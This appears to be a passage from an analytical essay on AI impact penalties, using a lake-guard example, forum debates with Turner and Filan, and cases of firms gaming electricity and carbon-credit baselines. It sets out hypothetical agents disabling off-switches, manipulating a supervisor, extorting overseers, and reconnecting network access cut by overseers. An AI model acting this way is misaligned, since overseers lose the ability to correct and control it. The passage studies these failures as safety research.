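Against this measure, the rival has to make the countermeasure destroy options. It could hang a glass ornament on the chain, so that cutting the chain smashes the ornament. If two of the original four states contained an intact ornament, the deviation is 0.2, even though the guard has gained five states elsewhere. The crusher also works, because nobody can turn gravel back into boulders.

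Letting gains cancel losses would remove this threat, but it would also leave some real damage unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues considered a related measure called empowerment, which tracks an agent's overall control over its future. An agent could swap the sushi on a conveyor belt for a vase and keep the same empowerment, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not count the destroyed sushi. They suggested giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps learned from human feedback. A low weight on glass ornaments would make the rival's trick fail, but only if someone had considered ornaments beforehand.

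The drawback of ignoring gains is that, in the gridworld tests, agents with losses-only measures disabled the off-switch.

### Whether the agent should answer for other people's reactions

Most of these tricks rely on penalizing the guard for what others do in response to it. Contributors to AI safety forums argued in 2018 about whether a penalty should cover those responses. In an earlier post, *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, Turner used "clinginess", the forum word for interference, and described a trade-off. A penalty that covers other people's reactions gives the agent a reason to stop them from reacting, while one that leaves them out lets the agent get other people to do what it would be penalized for doing itself.

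A commenter doubted that a penalty covering people's reactions would lead an agent to hold them in stasis, since that would be a very large effect. The commenter thought the penalty might simply discourage undue influence over people, which seemed good. Turner replied that he did not know how to measure "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset its own effects. The commenter raised a related problem with a proposal to compare events with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If the agent deflects an asteroid, everything people do afterwards departs from a default in which they are dead, so the agent has a reason to undo the rescue.

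As the argument continued in the discussion of AUP, one side held that the stepwise baseline removes the incentive to suppress reactions after the agent acts, because the new baseline already includes them. Before the agent acts, however, the reactions predicted in the rollout count toward the action's impact, so the agent prefers actions that people will respond to less. The commenter who made this point called it "ex ante clinginess" and thought it desirable overall, since it also discourages an agent from setting off a long chain of events and leaving others to take the blame. Turner agreed that a reasonable person would apply this property well, but he worried that an agent might constrain people's reactions in advance as much as it could.

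The lake example partly supports both positions. Suppose the guard can lock the crusher's control box before touching the valve, which adds 5 units of change. Saving 50 units of water then scores 100 − (50 + 10 + 5) = 35, so the guard defeats the threat. But if the extra 40 units came from the newspaper's readers, locking up the printing press would score better by the same calculation.

Turner's remedy was a rule he called intent verification, which heavily penalises any action that does not bring the agent closer to its goal than doing nothing would. Locking the press saves no water, so the rule prevents the guard from doing it, which protects the newspaper. But locking the control box saves no water either, so the rule prevents that too. The guard then has to leave the valve alone as well, so the rival's threat still works.

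In one case on Filan's list, the reaction comes from the agent's own supervisor. The agent works out one evening that its task the next day will probably be to bring about a new ice age. It could wait or manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch. A penalty that counts the supervisor's reactions favours the manipulation. Filan thought every published method, in its default form, failed this test. When a reader suggested that stepwise baselines might pass, Filan first defended his claim, then decided that his defence was wrong.

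### Warning of a disaster

Another objection in the AUP discussion was that the agent would not warn people about an approaching natural disaster if it expected them to prevent the disaster only when warned. More generally, the critic argued, the agent is allowed to warn of a disaster if and only if it is also allowed to cause one. A measure based on the absolute difference between a world with the disaster and a world without it assigns the same impact to preventing the disaster as to causing it.

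Turner disagreed. He expected AUP agents to prevent disasters that would not disable the agents themselves. He also thought the claimed equivalence was false, because an agent rewarded for saving people gains nothing extra by causing a disaster, and because it would avoid conduct that might lead people to shut it down. In any case, he considered saving humanity from a catastrophe a high-impact job, unsuited to a low-impact agent. He preferred to use such an agent as a technical adviser to help people design a system for that job.

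The critic objected that impact penalties exist to guard against incentives nobody foresaw, so it isn't enough to say that the agent has no known reason to cause a disaster. People might also fail to notice that the agent had caused it. And if the people in danger have some control over the agent, rescuing them preserves that control and so changes what the agent can achieve. Turner accepted the last point for very large disasters, but said he had been thinking of remote, local ones.

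The critic seems to be right about the size of the penalty, which matters more for a guard facing a rival than the motives that Turner's replies mostly address. Suppose the guard rings a bell instead of closing the valve. The townspeople run out, close the valve themselves, burst the pipe and put up 40 units of new fencing. Ringing the bell saves 50 units of water and scores 100 − (50 + 10 + 40) = 0. The more vigorously the town responds, the less likely the guard is to ring the bell. Relative reachability penalises causing a disaster more than preventing one, so it avoids this problem if the town's response closes off no options.

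### Three repairs

Designers could penalise only harm, exempt actions that restore an earlier state, or not count other people's voluntary reactions. The table shows how much someone would have to take before each guard would find it worth resisting, with λ = 1. Here the burst pipe counts as real harm and the saved water as restoration.

| Repair | Nothing attached | 40 boulders attached | 40 units of real damage attached |
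|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Penalise only harm | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Exempt restoration | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Ignore voluntary reactions | 10 | 10 if a crew acts, 50 if a machine does | 10 if a crew acts, 50 if a machine does |

Penalising only harm does best on these figures. Saving water and grinding boulders are no longer penalised, and the rival has to go back to threatening real damage. Lindner and colleagues give another reason to penalise only harm. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the total mass of waste. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste, and no value of λ fixes this.

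The drawback of a harm-only penalty is that someone has to specify what counts as harm. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan contrasted an agent that happens to alter next year's weather with one that deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city. Both change the weather a great deal, but people care only about the second. Lindner and colleagues note that a deviation measure can include such judgements, but that specifying them for every possible state invites the same mistakes as writing the original reward. Designers turned to impact penalties because they expected to forget things. A harm-only penalty leaves whatever they forget unprotected, and a rival can look for harmless things they mistakenly listed as harmful.

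Exempting restoration lets the guard lift the blockade and return water to the lake without penalty. The boulders still count, because grinding them restores nothing, so the crusher still protects 25 units. Designers must also choose the date to which the guard may restore the world. If they choose last Monday, the rival will act on Sunday, before the cutoff, and the guard may undo legitimate changes that people have made since Monday. An agent whose overseers cut off its network access on Tuesday could reconnect itself and call that restoration. To prevent this, designers would have to tell the agent whose restrictions it must accept, which an impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

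Excluding voluntary reactions from the impact measure defeats a rival that relies on a crew, and it removes the guard's reason to silence the newspaper. But it also lets an agent cause harm through other people without being penalized, and the rival can get around it by using a machine, so that nobody decides anything after the valve closes. Designers could extend the exemption to machines that someone else chose to install, but then they would have to trace each effect back to a choice and judge how free that choice was. Turner asked how an agent could distinguish, without value judgements, between forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase and taking an action after which that person decides to break one. He had no answer, and suspected that any concise solution would require hard judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

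## Making harmful acts look as if they would have happened anyway

The rivals discussed so far wanted the agent to hold back. A rival can also use the penalty to get the agent to do harm, by making sure that the same harm would happen if the agent did nothing. The baseline then already includes the damage, so the agent incurs no penalty for causing it.

### Draining the lake without a penalty

Suppose the town has a second impact-limited agent, which does repairs and has no duty to guard the water. It would earn 20 points for mending a pipe on the lake bed, but it can reach the pipe only by opening the sluice and letting out all 100 units of water. With λ = 1 and an initial inaction baseline, the repair scores 20 − 100 = −80, so the agent leaves the pipe alone.

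The rival owns a reservoir downstream, where the water would be worth 50 units to it. It doesn't open the sluice itself because the town would fine it 60 units. Instead, it commits to opening the sluice at dusk unless the agent has already done so. The lake now ends the day empty even if the agent does nothing, so draining it causes no deviation from the baseline, and the agent accepts with a score of +20. The rival gets its water without paying the fine. The town loses 100 units that it would have kept without the rival's commitment.

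The rival was glad to carry out its pumping order, but it would lose 10 by carrying out this threat. If the agent refused and the rival could still reconsider, the rival would back down. The trick therefore works only if the rival really commits to the threat or bluffs convincingly. If the agent assigns probability p to the rival carrying out the threat, it expects a penalty of 100(1 − p) for draining the lake, and it drains the lake when p is above 80%.

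The rival doesn't have to match all the damage. If it commits to letting out c units, the agent's penalty is λ(100 − c), and the agent accepts when

c > 100 − 20/λ

That is 80 units at λ = 1 and 98 units at λ = 10. If the rival commits to the full 100, no penalty weight deters the agent.

The starting-state baseline doesn't help here either. Draining the lake still scores −80, but doing nothing now scores −100, because the rival will empty the lake and the agent is penalized for that too. The agent therefore scores higher by draining the lake itself, unless it can easily stop the rival.

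The same thing can happen without a rival. Suppose two identical repair agents, with identical penalties, would each earn 20 points for work on the lake bed. If each expects the other to drain the lake, the lake is empty in each agent's baseline, so both are willing to drain it. If each expects the other to leave the lake alone, both leave it alone. Whether they drain the lake therefore depends only on what they expect of each other.

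### When the excuse is a fair one

Designers can't ban the excuse that a harm would have happened anyway, because sometimes it is true. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of its untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. But everyone who dies after the first treatment would have died without it, whereas half of those killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated.

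Richens and colleagues measure harm as the expected loss of utility compared with a default action, which here is no treatment. The first treatment causes a harm of 0 and the second a harm of 0.1. They subtract λ times the harm from ordinary utility, which gives the formula the same structure as an impact penalty. If the formula ignored what would have happened anyway, the two treatments would score the same.

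The doctor can fairly say that the patient would have died anyway, because how deadly the disease is doesn't depend on whether it excuses the doctor. The repair agent can't fairly say the same about the lake, because the rival makes its commitment in order to excuse the agent.

### Turner's three comparisons

In a 2018 post on clinginess, Turner tried to work out which effects an agent should be responsible for when other people are also making choices. He used a stochastic game, in which the situation changes each turn depending on the players' moves and chance. One player is a machine and the other is a human who can represent everyone else. The machine can always do nothing (a no-op).

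He began with a game of one turn. The machine answers for

effects(human's policy, machine's policy) − effects(human's policy, no-op)

where "effects" means everything that follows from the two policies together, immediately or later. Turner called this the naive counterfactual. It works for a single turn because the human has no chance to respond to what the machine does.

With more turns, the human can see the machine's move and react, and the naive comparison attributes that reaction to the machine. Turner first considered games in which earlier moves don't affect what later moves can do. For these, he had the human in the "do nothing" baseline act as if they had seen the machine's real moves, even though the machine does nothing there. The human then behaves the same way in both cases and the reaction cancels out, much as in the fixed-actions reading of inaction.

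This second version fails when one move makes another possible. In Turner's example, the machine pushes a vase to the left and the human decides to break it, which the human could not have done without the push. When the machine does nothing in the comparison, the human tries to break the vase and fails. The machine therefore gets the blame for the human's decision.

His third version goes turn by turn. For each turn, the machine runs two simulations. In one it follows its plan up to and including that turn and then stops, and in the other it stops one turn earlier. Effects that appear only in the first simulation are the ones the machine may have to answer for. By the turn when the human breaks the vase, both simulations already contain the push, so the breakage appears in both. (The simulations for the push itself also have to leave out the human's later decision, or the machine would get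 the blame at that point instead.)

Turner noticed that this would still penalise harm that never happens. If a machine pushes a vase off a table and then catches it, the vase still breaks in the simulation that stops after the push. He therefore added the condition that the machine is penalised for an effect only if the same effect occurs at the same time step in the real outcome. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan, not with the number of people involved.

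The analysis assumes that the machine predicts everything perfectly and can identify every relevant agent. It also at first treats effects as separate events that happen to particular objects, though Turner sketched a way to drop this last assumption.

### Does exact matching block the excuse?

Turner argued that an agent could not escape the penalty in his third version by hiding its effects among those that would have happened anyway. If a large asteroid were about to hit the Earth, for example, the agent would avoid a penalty for destructive acts only if it caused the same damage, to the same objects, in the same way and at the same time step as the asteroid would have. He thought this was practically impossible under his assumption of perfect prediction.

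The sluice is a harder test. The table gives the repair agent's score for draining the lake at noon, with λ = 1. The first two comparisons use only the lake's level at the end of the day.

| What the rival arranges | Naive comparison | Others act as if they saw the draining | Turn by turn with exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crew opens the sluice at dusk unless the agent has done so | +20 | −80 | −80 |
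| A timer opens it at dusk whatever the agent does | +20 | +20 | −80 |
| A timer opens it at noon whatever the agent does | +20 | +20 | +20 |

In the first row, the second comparison has the crew behave as if it had seen the agent drain the lake. The crew stays at home, the lake in the comparison stays full, and the agent incurs the whole penalty. A timer goes off whatever the agent does, so this comparison doesn't remove its effect. Exact matching handles the dusk timer because the lake would have emptied six hours later.

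The noon timer defeats all three. An agent can easily open a particular sluice at a particular time, though no agent could reproduce an asteroid strike in every detail. Perfect prediction helps the agent, since it knows when the timer will go off and can plan its repair for that moment. Turner later mentioned an example that others had suggested, in which an agent gives someone a cancer cure that also kills them just when they would have died anyway. He wasn't sure whether this should count as a kind of offsetting, and he doubted that anyone could separate the effects of an action so cleanly.

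However, the noon timer isn't much use to this rival. It opens the sluice whatever the agent does, so the rival pays a fine of 60 for water worth 50. If the fine were 40, the rival would drain the lake without the agent's help. To profit from the trick, the rival must arrange for a crew to open the sluice only if the agent doesn't, and a crew that waits to see whether the agent acts will normally act later than the agent would have.

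The rival could shorten the wait by installing a machine that checks the sluice at noon and opens it within the same time step if the agent hasn't. Whether this works depends on whether the machine counts as another player. A reader of Turner's post suggested that the comparison treat every process that can react to the agent as it treats the human. The machine would then leave the sluice alone in the comparison, as if it had detected the agent opening it, and the agent would refuse the repair.

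Shorter time steps would also expose the machine's delay, but they would make the matching stricter for harmless acts too. An agent that turned off the street lamps one minute before the caretaker would be penalized for every lamp.

### Preventing something worse

Philosophers call the rival's trick preemption. In an example that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so there is no harm if we simply compare what happened with what would have happened without Alice's theft. Their solution is to assume in the comparison that Eve still does what she actually did, which was nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs if Alice doesn't steal them, so her theft counts as harm. This is close to Turner's second version and gives the same answer for the crew at the sluice.

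*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) reaches a similar verdict by different reasoning. In its example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack harmed him because it actually caused his death, which left him worse off than a default level of wellbeing. A rival can't change that default by committing to do more damage, although someone still has to choose the default.

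Holding other people's conduct fixed can also give the wrong answer. Richens and colleagues describe two cases with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him so that he dies without pain. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him, but it seems wrong to say that she harmed him by shooting him. The first verdict requires holding Eve's conduct fixed, while the second requires letting it change depending on what Alice does. Richens and colleagues conclude that these are different kinds of harm and that no single formula covers both.

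Similarly, suppose the rival is about to pump all 100 units out of the lake for its own reasons, and the repair agent can stop this by letting out 50, which leaves the water below the pump's intake. The town would award the agent 20 points for doing so. For simplicity, assume the penalty counts only lost water. If the comparison holds the rival's conduct fixed, the agent counts as having lost the town 50 units and would score 20 − 50 = −30, so it refuses and the town loses all 100. If the comparison lets the rival respond, the agent scores +20 for releasing the water, so it accepts and the town keeps 50 units.

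Holding the rival's conduct fixed is therefore right when the rival wants the agent to drain the lake and wrong when the agent is trying to save what it can. The two cases differ in why the rival made its plans, which neither formula includes. A designer could apply the earlier test of intention, but a rival that wanted the agent to open the sluice would have reason to pretend that it was going to open the sluice itself anyway.

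### Restraining people or using them

Removing other people's choices from the penalty brings back Turner's trade-off between an agent that restrains people and one that uses them, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the agent.

Suppose the repair agent can earn 20 points by mending an irrigation pipe. The repair itself drains nothing, but farmers will then use the pipe to draw 30 extra units of water. If the agent is penalized for the water the farmers draw, the repair scores −10. Locking their taps first adds 5 units of change but raises the score to 15, so the agent mends the pipe and locks the taps. If the agent isn't penalized for what the farmers draw, it scores 20 by mending the pipe and leaving the taps alone, as the town wanted.

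In the example of the pipe on the lake bed, an agent that isn't held responsible for other people's choices can get a farmer to open the sluice, then make the repair with no penalty. Turner thought that an agent able to affect a person only from outside, by changing what they experience, could threaten them with something terrible. An agent less clearly separated from the person might have more direct means of coercion. He thought an extra penalty for getting rid of people would not solve this, because other forms of coercion would remain.

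The reader who wanted to include reacting processes suggested a different trade-off, in which the turn-by-turn comparison avoids offsetting but leaves a reason to manipulate people, while the naive comparison removes that reason but allows offsetting. The reader wrote that some combination might avoid both problems.

The two penalties can be combined by calculating both and applying the larger. This prevents harm through the rival's crew, where the naive penalty is 0 but the turn-by-turn penalty is 100, and through the farmer, where those values are reversed. With the irrigation pipe, though, the naive penalty of 30 is the larger one, so the agent still has a reason to restrain people and goes back to locking the taps.

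A better solution would separate acceptable influence from manipulation, so that the agent was held responsible for the farmer it had threatened but not for the farmers who used a new pipe. Turner doubted that anyone could do this without value judgements, as his question about breaking a vase at gunpoint suggested. When another reader proposed a measure that would rate manipulation as very high-impact, Turner replied that manipulation was hard to define robustly, since people's views about free will carry a lot of value judgements. He had worked on the problem only briefly and thought he might well have missed a better approach. He guessed that a better approach would either restrict what the parties know in the comparison at each time step or use something like the Shapley value.

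### Whether a penalised agent could practise extortion

The threat to the farmer resembles a case that a commenter raised on another of Turner's posts. The commenter worried that an AI might deliberately cause extreme suffering as part of an extortion scheme, and asked whether an impact measure would prevent this. Turner thought AUP would, because it limits how hard an agent tries and discourages actions that change how likely people are to keep the agent running. Extortion works only if the victims know about it, so an agent that extorted its overseers couldn't hide it from them.

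The commenter answered that causing suffering might require very little physical change, so extortion could be the lowest-impact way to reach some goals. The agent might extort a different group of people and force them to keep quiet. Or it might force its overseers to leave it on until the time they had already planned to turn it off.

Turner replied that any power the agent gained by extortion would add to the penalty, however small the physical change. He also thought the threat against the overseers would not be credible. In the rollout for each action, the agent does nothing after taking it, which gives people in that simulation a chance to respond. The commenter still had no clear sense of how such an agent would behave and asked for realistic examples. Turner also considered preventing temporary harm a bonus, whereas the commenter thought it was part of what impact measures were for.

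Turner's point about credibility depends on what the overseers in the simulation know. If they know that the agent will do nothing more, they can safely switch it off, and this risk of shutdown increases the agent's penalty for making the threat. If they see only the threat and follow their existing policies, they may obey, and the agent then gets no extra penalty for risking shutdown.

The commenter seems to be right that a small act can be enough. At the lake, the agent could say a single sentence that gets the farmer to open the sluice. The penalty for that sentence is about 100 if the agent is held responsible for the farmer's reaction, and close to zero otherwise. Whether the penalty prevents extortion therefore depends on how the designers settle the earlier trade-off.

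### Dividing the damage with the Shapley value

All three of Turner's comparisons make the agent answer for an effect in full or not at all. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total among the parties. Imagine that they join one at a time. Each party's contribution is the change in the total when it joins, and its share is the average of its contributions over every possible order. With n parties, party i's share is

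Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parties in the group, and v is the total for a group.

For the lake, let v be the damage when the parties in the group follow their policies and everyone else does nothing. The repair agent alone would cause 100 units of damage. So would the rival alone, because it opens the sluice if the agent doesn't. Together they also cause 100. Whichever party joins the group first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a share of 50.

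With λ = 1, draining the lake scores 20 − 50 = −30. The agent does better by refusing, because the rival then causes the damage alone and the agent's share is zero. The rival's commitment halves the penalty, which changes the agent's behaviour for any λ between 0.2 and 0.4. In that range, the agent would refuse if it were penalised for all the damage, but it accepts when it is penalised for half.

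A rival can shift the shares further by threatening something worse. If it commits to causing c units of damage unless the agent drains the lake, the agent's share is (100 + 100 − c)/2, or 100 − c/2. With λ = 1, the agent accepts once c is above 160. For example, if the rival commits to draining the lake and also doing 70 units of damage to farmland, the agent's share falls to 15 and the agent accepts at +5. The naive comparison required a threat of only 80 units, so the Shapley value doubles the threat the rival needs.

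The rival can also shift the shares by splitting into several parties. Suppose it sets up five firms, and each commits to opening the sluice if nobody else has. Any one of the six parties (the agent and the five firms) would empty the lake on its own, so each has a share of 100/6, or about 16.7, and the agent accepts at +3.3. The designers could treat the five firms as one party and bring the agent's share back to 50, but they would need to know who owned them. If they applied the same rule to five unconnected neighbours, they would be treating separate decisions as one.

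Researchers have mostly studied this kind of division among machines that work together. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with robots that cause little or no harm alone but cause side effects together, such as warehouse robots carrying boxes of different sizes. The robots receive a joint penalty, which a separate component converts into individual penalties by estimating what would have happened if each robot had behaved differently. None of the robots gains by shifting blame to another, so the method has not been tested against an agent like the rival.

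*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several ways to divide blame when a team falls short of its best possible performance. The simplest, marginal contribution, assigns each agent blame for the improvement it could have made by changing its own policy alone. In one of the paper's test environments, four agents had to take up a formation, and at least two had to change their behaviour for the team to succeed, so marginal contribution assigned no blame to any of them. In the lake example, it would likewise assign no blame to the agent or the rival, because the water drains away unless both hold back.

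The Shapley value always distributes the whole shortfall, but it can give an agent a reason to do its job worse. In another environment, one agent trained on a model of a second agent's behavior and could then override the second agent's moves for a penalty. The first agent's Shapley share of the blame was lower with some inaccurate models than with an accurate one. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can distribute the whole shortfall, treat equal contributors equally, assign nothing to those who contribute nothing, and also never increase an agent's blame when it performs better.

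A proposed compromise, called average participation, takes every possible group and divides the improvement that the group could have made equally among the members who make a difference. It then averages over the groups. This method distributes less blame in total, as the lake example shows. Three groups are possible there: the agent alone, the rival alone, and both together. Only the two together could have saved the water, so averaging over the three groups gives a total blame of 100/3, half of it assigned to the agent.

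| Way of dividing the damage | Agent's share | Score for draining the lake, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 | +20 |
| Average participation | 16.7 | +3.3 |
| Shapley value | 50 | −30 |

All these figures depend on knowing what the rival would have done. When the agents' policies were uncertain, Triantafyllou and colleagues found in experiments that using the best estimate of each policy typically gave an agent too much blame. They suggest calculating each agent's share of the blame under every plausible set of policies and using the lowest, in the spirit of Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

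That rule makes sense for a court, but in an impact penalty it would reward bluffing. If the overseers couldn't rule out that the rival meant what it said, the agent's share would be 50 even if the rival was never going to touch the sluice. Using the highest plausible share would bring the agent's share back to 100, but would also penalise the agent in full whenever the harm really might have happened without it.

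## Evidence that people and firms exploit baselines and predictable restraint

No published experiment appears to have tested an impact-penalised agent against a rival that knows about the penalty and can gain by exploiting it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) uses test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, which are more dynamic than the scripted gridworlds. An agent builds or removes patterns on a grid while other patterns appear at random. A simple impact penalty made the agent destroy the new patterns, because this brought the grid closer to its initial state. A rival could provoke such interference by generating patterns on purpose, but SafeLife contains no agent that would gain from doing so.

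Evidence of deliberate exploitation therefore has to come from other settings. The best-documented settings are markets that pay firms for the difference between what they did and what they would otherwise have done.

### Two paper mills and a five-day baseline

Grid operators pay some large customers to use less electricity when power is scarce, an arrangement called demand response. The payment depends on the customer's baseline, the amount it would have used without the payment. The operator can't measure this, so it estimates the baseline from past consumption, which the customer controls.

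In a programme that New England's grid operator introduced in 2005, a new customer's baseline was its average consumption in each hour of the day over its first five business days. The operator then updated the baseline daily, but left out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut back. The lowest permitted offer was $50 per megawatt-hour, usually below the market price, so a customer that offered $50 every day could keep roughly the same baseline for months.

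*Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which polices US wholesale power markets, describes how a paper mill in Maine inflated its baseline. The mill, Rumford Paper, normally made nearly all its own electricity. In July 2007, during the five days used to set its baseline, it ran its generator 30 to 40 megawatts below the usual level and bought replacement power for $120,000. It then returned the generator to normal and claimed the difference as a reduction every working day for over six months. New England's electricity customers paid $3.34 million for cuts that never happened, and the mill received $2.84 million of it. An energy consultant had proposed the plan. Rumford's senior managers repeatedly asked whether it was legitimate before they agreed, and they expected to recover the $120,000 within a week.

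Lincoln Paper and Tissue, also in Maine, did the same on a smaller scale, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013). On each of the five days, its grid purchases rose from about 16 megawatts to 19 shortly before the programme's hours began at 7 a.m., and fell back at 6 p.m. The extra power cost about $10,000. The programme then paid out $445,901, of which Lincoln received $379,016. Lincoln had confirmed with the company that enrolled it that accepted offers would freeze the baseline.

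Lincoln argued that nobody had told it how to set a baseline and that its old generator was too unreliable to count as part of normal operations. FERC replied that customers only had to run their plants as usual. Cutting back the generator only in the measured hours lost money and served no legitimate purpose. One witness testified that Lincoln would probably not have cut it back without the programme. This is close to the behavioural test of intention described earlier, which is whether someone would act the same way if the action no longer affected the measurement.

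The grid operator's market monitor spotted the irregularities and referred them to FERC. Lincoln's penalty was $5 million. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) also lists penalties of $7.5 million for the consultancy and $1.25 million for the consultant. Rumford agreed to a $10 million penalty but had gone bankrupt, so FERC accepted a total of $3.04 million, only $200,000 more than the mill had received.

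### Stadium lights and wasted gas

Shorter measuring periods can be even easier to exploit. PJM, the grid operator for the Baltimore area, let some customers use their consumption in the two hours before an emergency as their baseline. It also gave many of them two hours' notice, so they learned of the emergency just as the measuring period began.

A second settlement, FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with the demand-response company Enerwise, concerns Baltimore's sports stadiums. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could before demand-response events. In September 2010, witnesses told PJM that the lights at the Camden Yards baseball park had come on immediately after PJM announced an emergency, on a day when the Orioles weren't playing there. Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty, spend $500,000 on better metering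 and controls, and return $20,726.

The $20,726 came from Enerwise's claim to 1.8 megawatts of reductions that the stadiums' generators could not reliably deliver, not from the lights. PJM noticed the odd consumption in 2010 early enough that neither party earned anything from it that year. The lights are therefore good evidence of how someone can inflate a same-day baseline, but not evidence that doing so is profitable.

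A later case involved far more money. Linde separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon at a plant in Indiana that can draw 330 megawatts. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, calculated the plant's baseline from days in the previous 45 on which MISO had not accepted an offer from the plant to cut back. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) explains that Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set its baseline for the next 38. Linde kept consumption high for about a week without making offers, then collected payments for about six weeks while consuming at a lower level it had already planned. From 2020 it also ran some equipment only to use more electricity, and vented the resulting gases into the air. Linde returned $48.5 million and paid a $10.5 million penalty, and the utility that had represented it in the market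 returned $7.7 million.

Like Linde, the Arkansas mill Big River Steel had to repay MISO's customers. Utility Dive reports that the mill settled with FERC by repaying $15.9 million and accepting a $6 million fine.

Investigators caught these cases, which left behind meter readings, emails or testimony. They show that some firms will calculate how to move a baseline and spend money to do it, but we can't use them to estimate what share of firms do so.

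### Changing the electricity rules

In February 2008, New England's operator first raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour, so that it would accept offers less often and more ordinary days would enter the baseline average. Redesigning the baseline could have taken several months to more than a year. The price change stopped Lincoln at once, and the operator accepted Lincoln's last offer on 7 February.

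Lincoln's figures help explain why this fix works. It cost the mill about $2,000 a day to inflate its baseline, and each paid day brought in about $3,000. Five days of inflated consumption had supported roughly 125 paid days. If Lincoln had needed to inflate its consumption on every unpaid day, it would have made money only if more than 40% of days were paid. The higher minimum price would also have raised the payment on accepted days, so the real break-even point would have been lower. The drawback of the fix is that the operator also accepts fewer offers from honest customers.

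MISO's baseline already included ordinary days, but Linde could choose which days counted as ordinary by not making offers on them. In 2023, MISO's independent market monitor proposed requiring a minimum offer price and signed statements of how much electricity customers expected to use, according to RTO Insider's *IMM Presses MISO for New Rules After DR Market Gaming* (2023).

A self-reported baseline of this kind needs a penalty for false reports. Suppose a mill would use 16 megawatts but reports 19, and electricity is worth $100 per megawatt-hour. The operator calls for cuts in one hour out of ten, chosen at random. The false report earns the mill $300 in each hour when cuts are called, or $30 an hour on average. If the mill pays a penalty in the other nine hours for each megawatt-hour by which its consumption differs from its report, lying stops being profitable once the penalty exceeds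 about $11 per megawatt-hour.

The mill could avoid the penalty by actually using 19 megawatts in the uncalled hours, as Linde might have done. Even if power cost only $50 per megawatt-hour, this would cost the mill $135 an hour on average, far more than the $30. But the calculation assumes calls are rare and unpredictable. Emergencies tend to come when demand peaks, which customers can often foresee, and New England's operator had accepted Lincoln's offers almost every working day. None of these cases tested a scheme with random calls, so they provide no evidence about how well one works in practice.

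MISO has instead tightened its tests of demand resources. *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (Troutman Energy Report, 2025) describes rules, accepted by FERC in 2025, that require many customers to demonstrate a real reduction in consumption and some to show their full registered capacity. The rules were meant to deter fraud, according to RTO Insider's *ER25-2845*.

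The Enerwise case suggests that a test on a date the customer knows in advance can show what the customer can arrange for one day, which may differ from what it can do in an emergency. PJM's 2009 rules also required a test, but let the company choose when to hold it. Enerwise sent an engineer to the stadiums with a temporary fix so that both generators would run together that day. It had also told the staff to raise consumption beforehand, which made the reduction look larger.

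### Refrigerant plants paid to destroy their waste

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries sell credits for cutting greenhouse gas emissions below a baseline. Some of its largest projects destroyed HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The rules treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits. The campaign group CDM Watch (2011) put the running cost at under ten US cents per credit for plants that already had the equipment. A plant could therefore make more money from destroying HFC-23 than from selling the refrigerant.

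Regulators had foreseen the problem and limited credits to each plant's highest annual refrigerant output between 2000 and 2004. They also capped the waste eligible for credits at 3% of refrigerant output, or at the plant's lowest annual rate in that period if that was lower. The plants had to file monitoring reports, which show how they behaved when the credits ran out.

Schneider (2011) found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. Total refrigerant production also seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. The CDM Meth Panel, the UN panel responsible for the crediting method, found a similar pattern in its *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*. Twelve plants stopped production when they reached their cap, six kept producing above it, and two stayed below.

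The stoppages are strong evidence that credits were driving production, since a plant making refrigerant for its customers would have little reason to stop at that exact figure. They are weaker evidence that managers were deliberately making more waste per tonne, because that rate also depends on the catalyst and how heavily the plant is running, and the CDM Meth Panel noted that the average rate had been falling.

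Regulators suspended the method in 2010, and a later version lowered the cap on the waste rate to 1%. CDM Watch had called for 0.2%, arguing that even at 1% the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant cost to make. The European Union and New Zealand barred companies in their carbon markets from using HFC-23 credits.

A baseline drawn from past years may also fail if people learn about it before those years are over. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, point out that the crediting programme became public in 2003, while the baseline period ran to the end of 2004. Managers therefore had time to raise their emissions before the baseline was fixed, and earlier research had found evidence that they did. The rules did keep out new plants, because a plant needed at least three years of operation in the baseline period to qualify.

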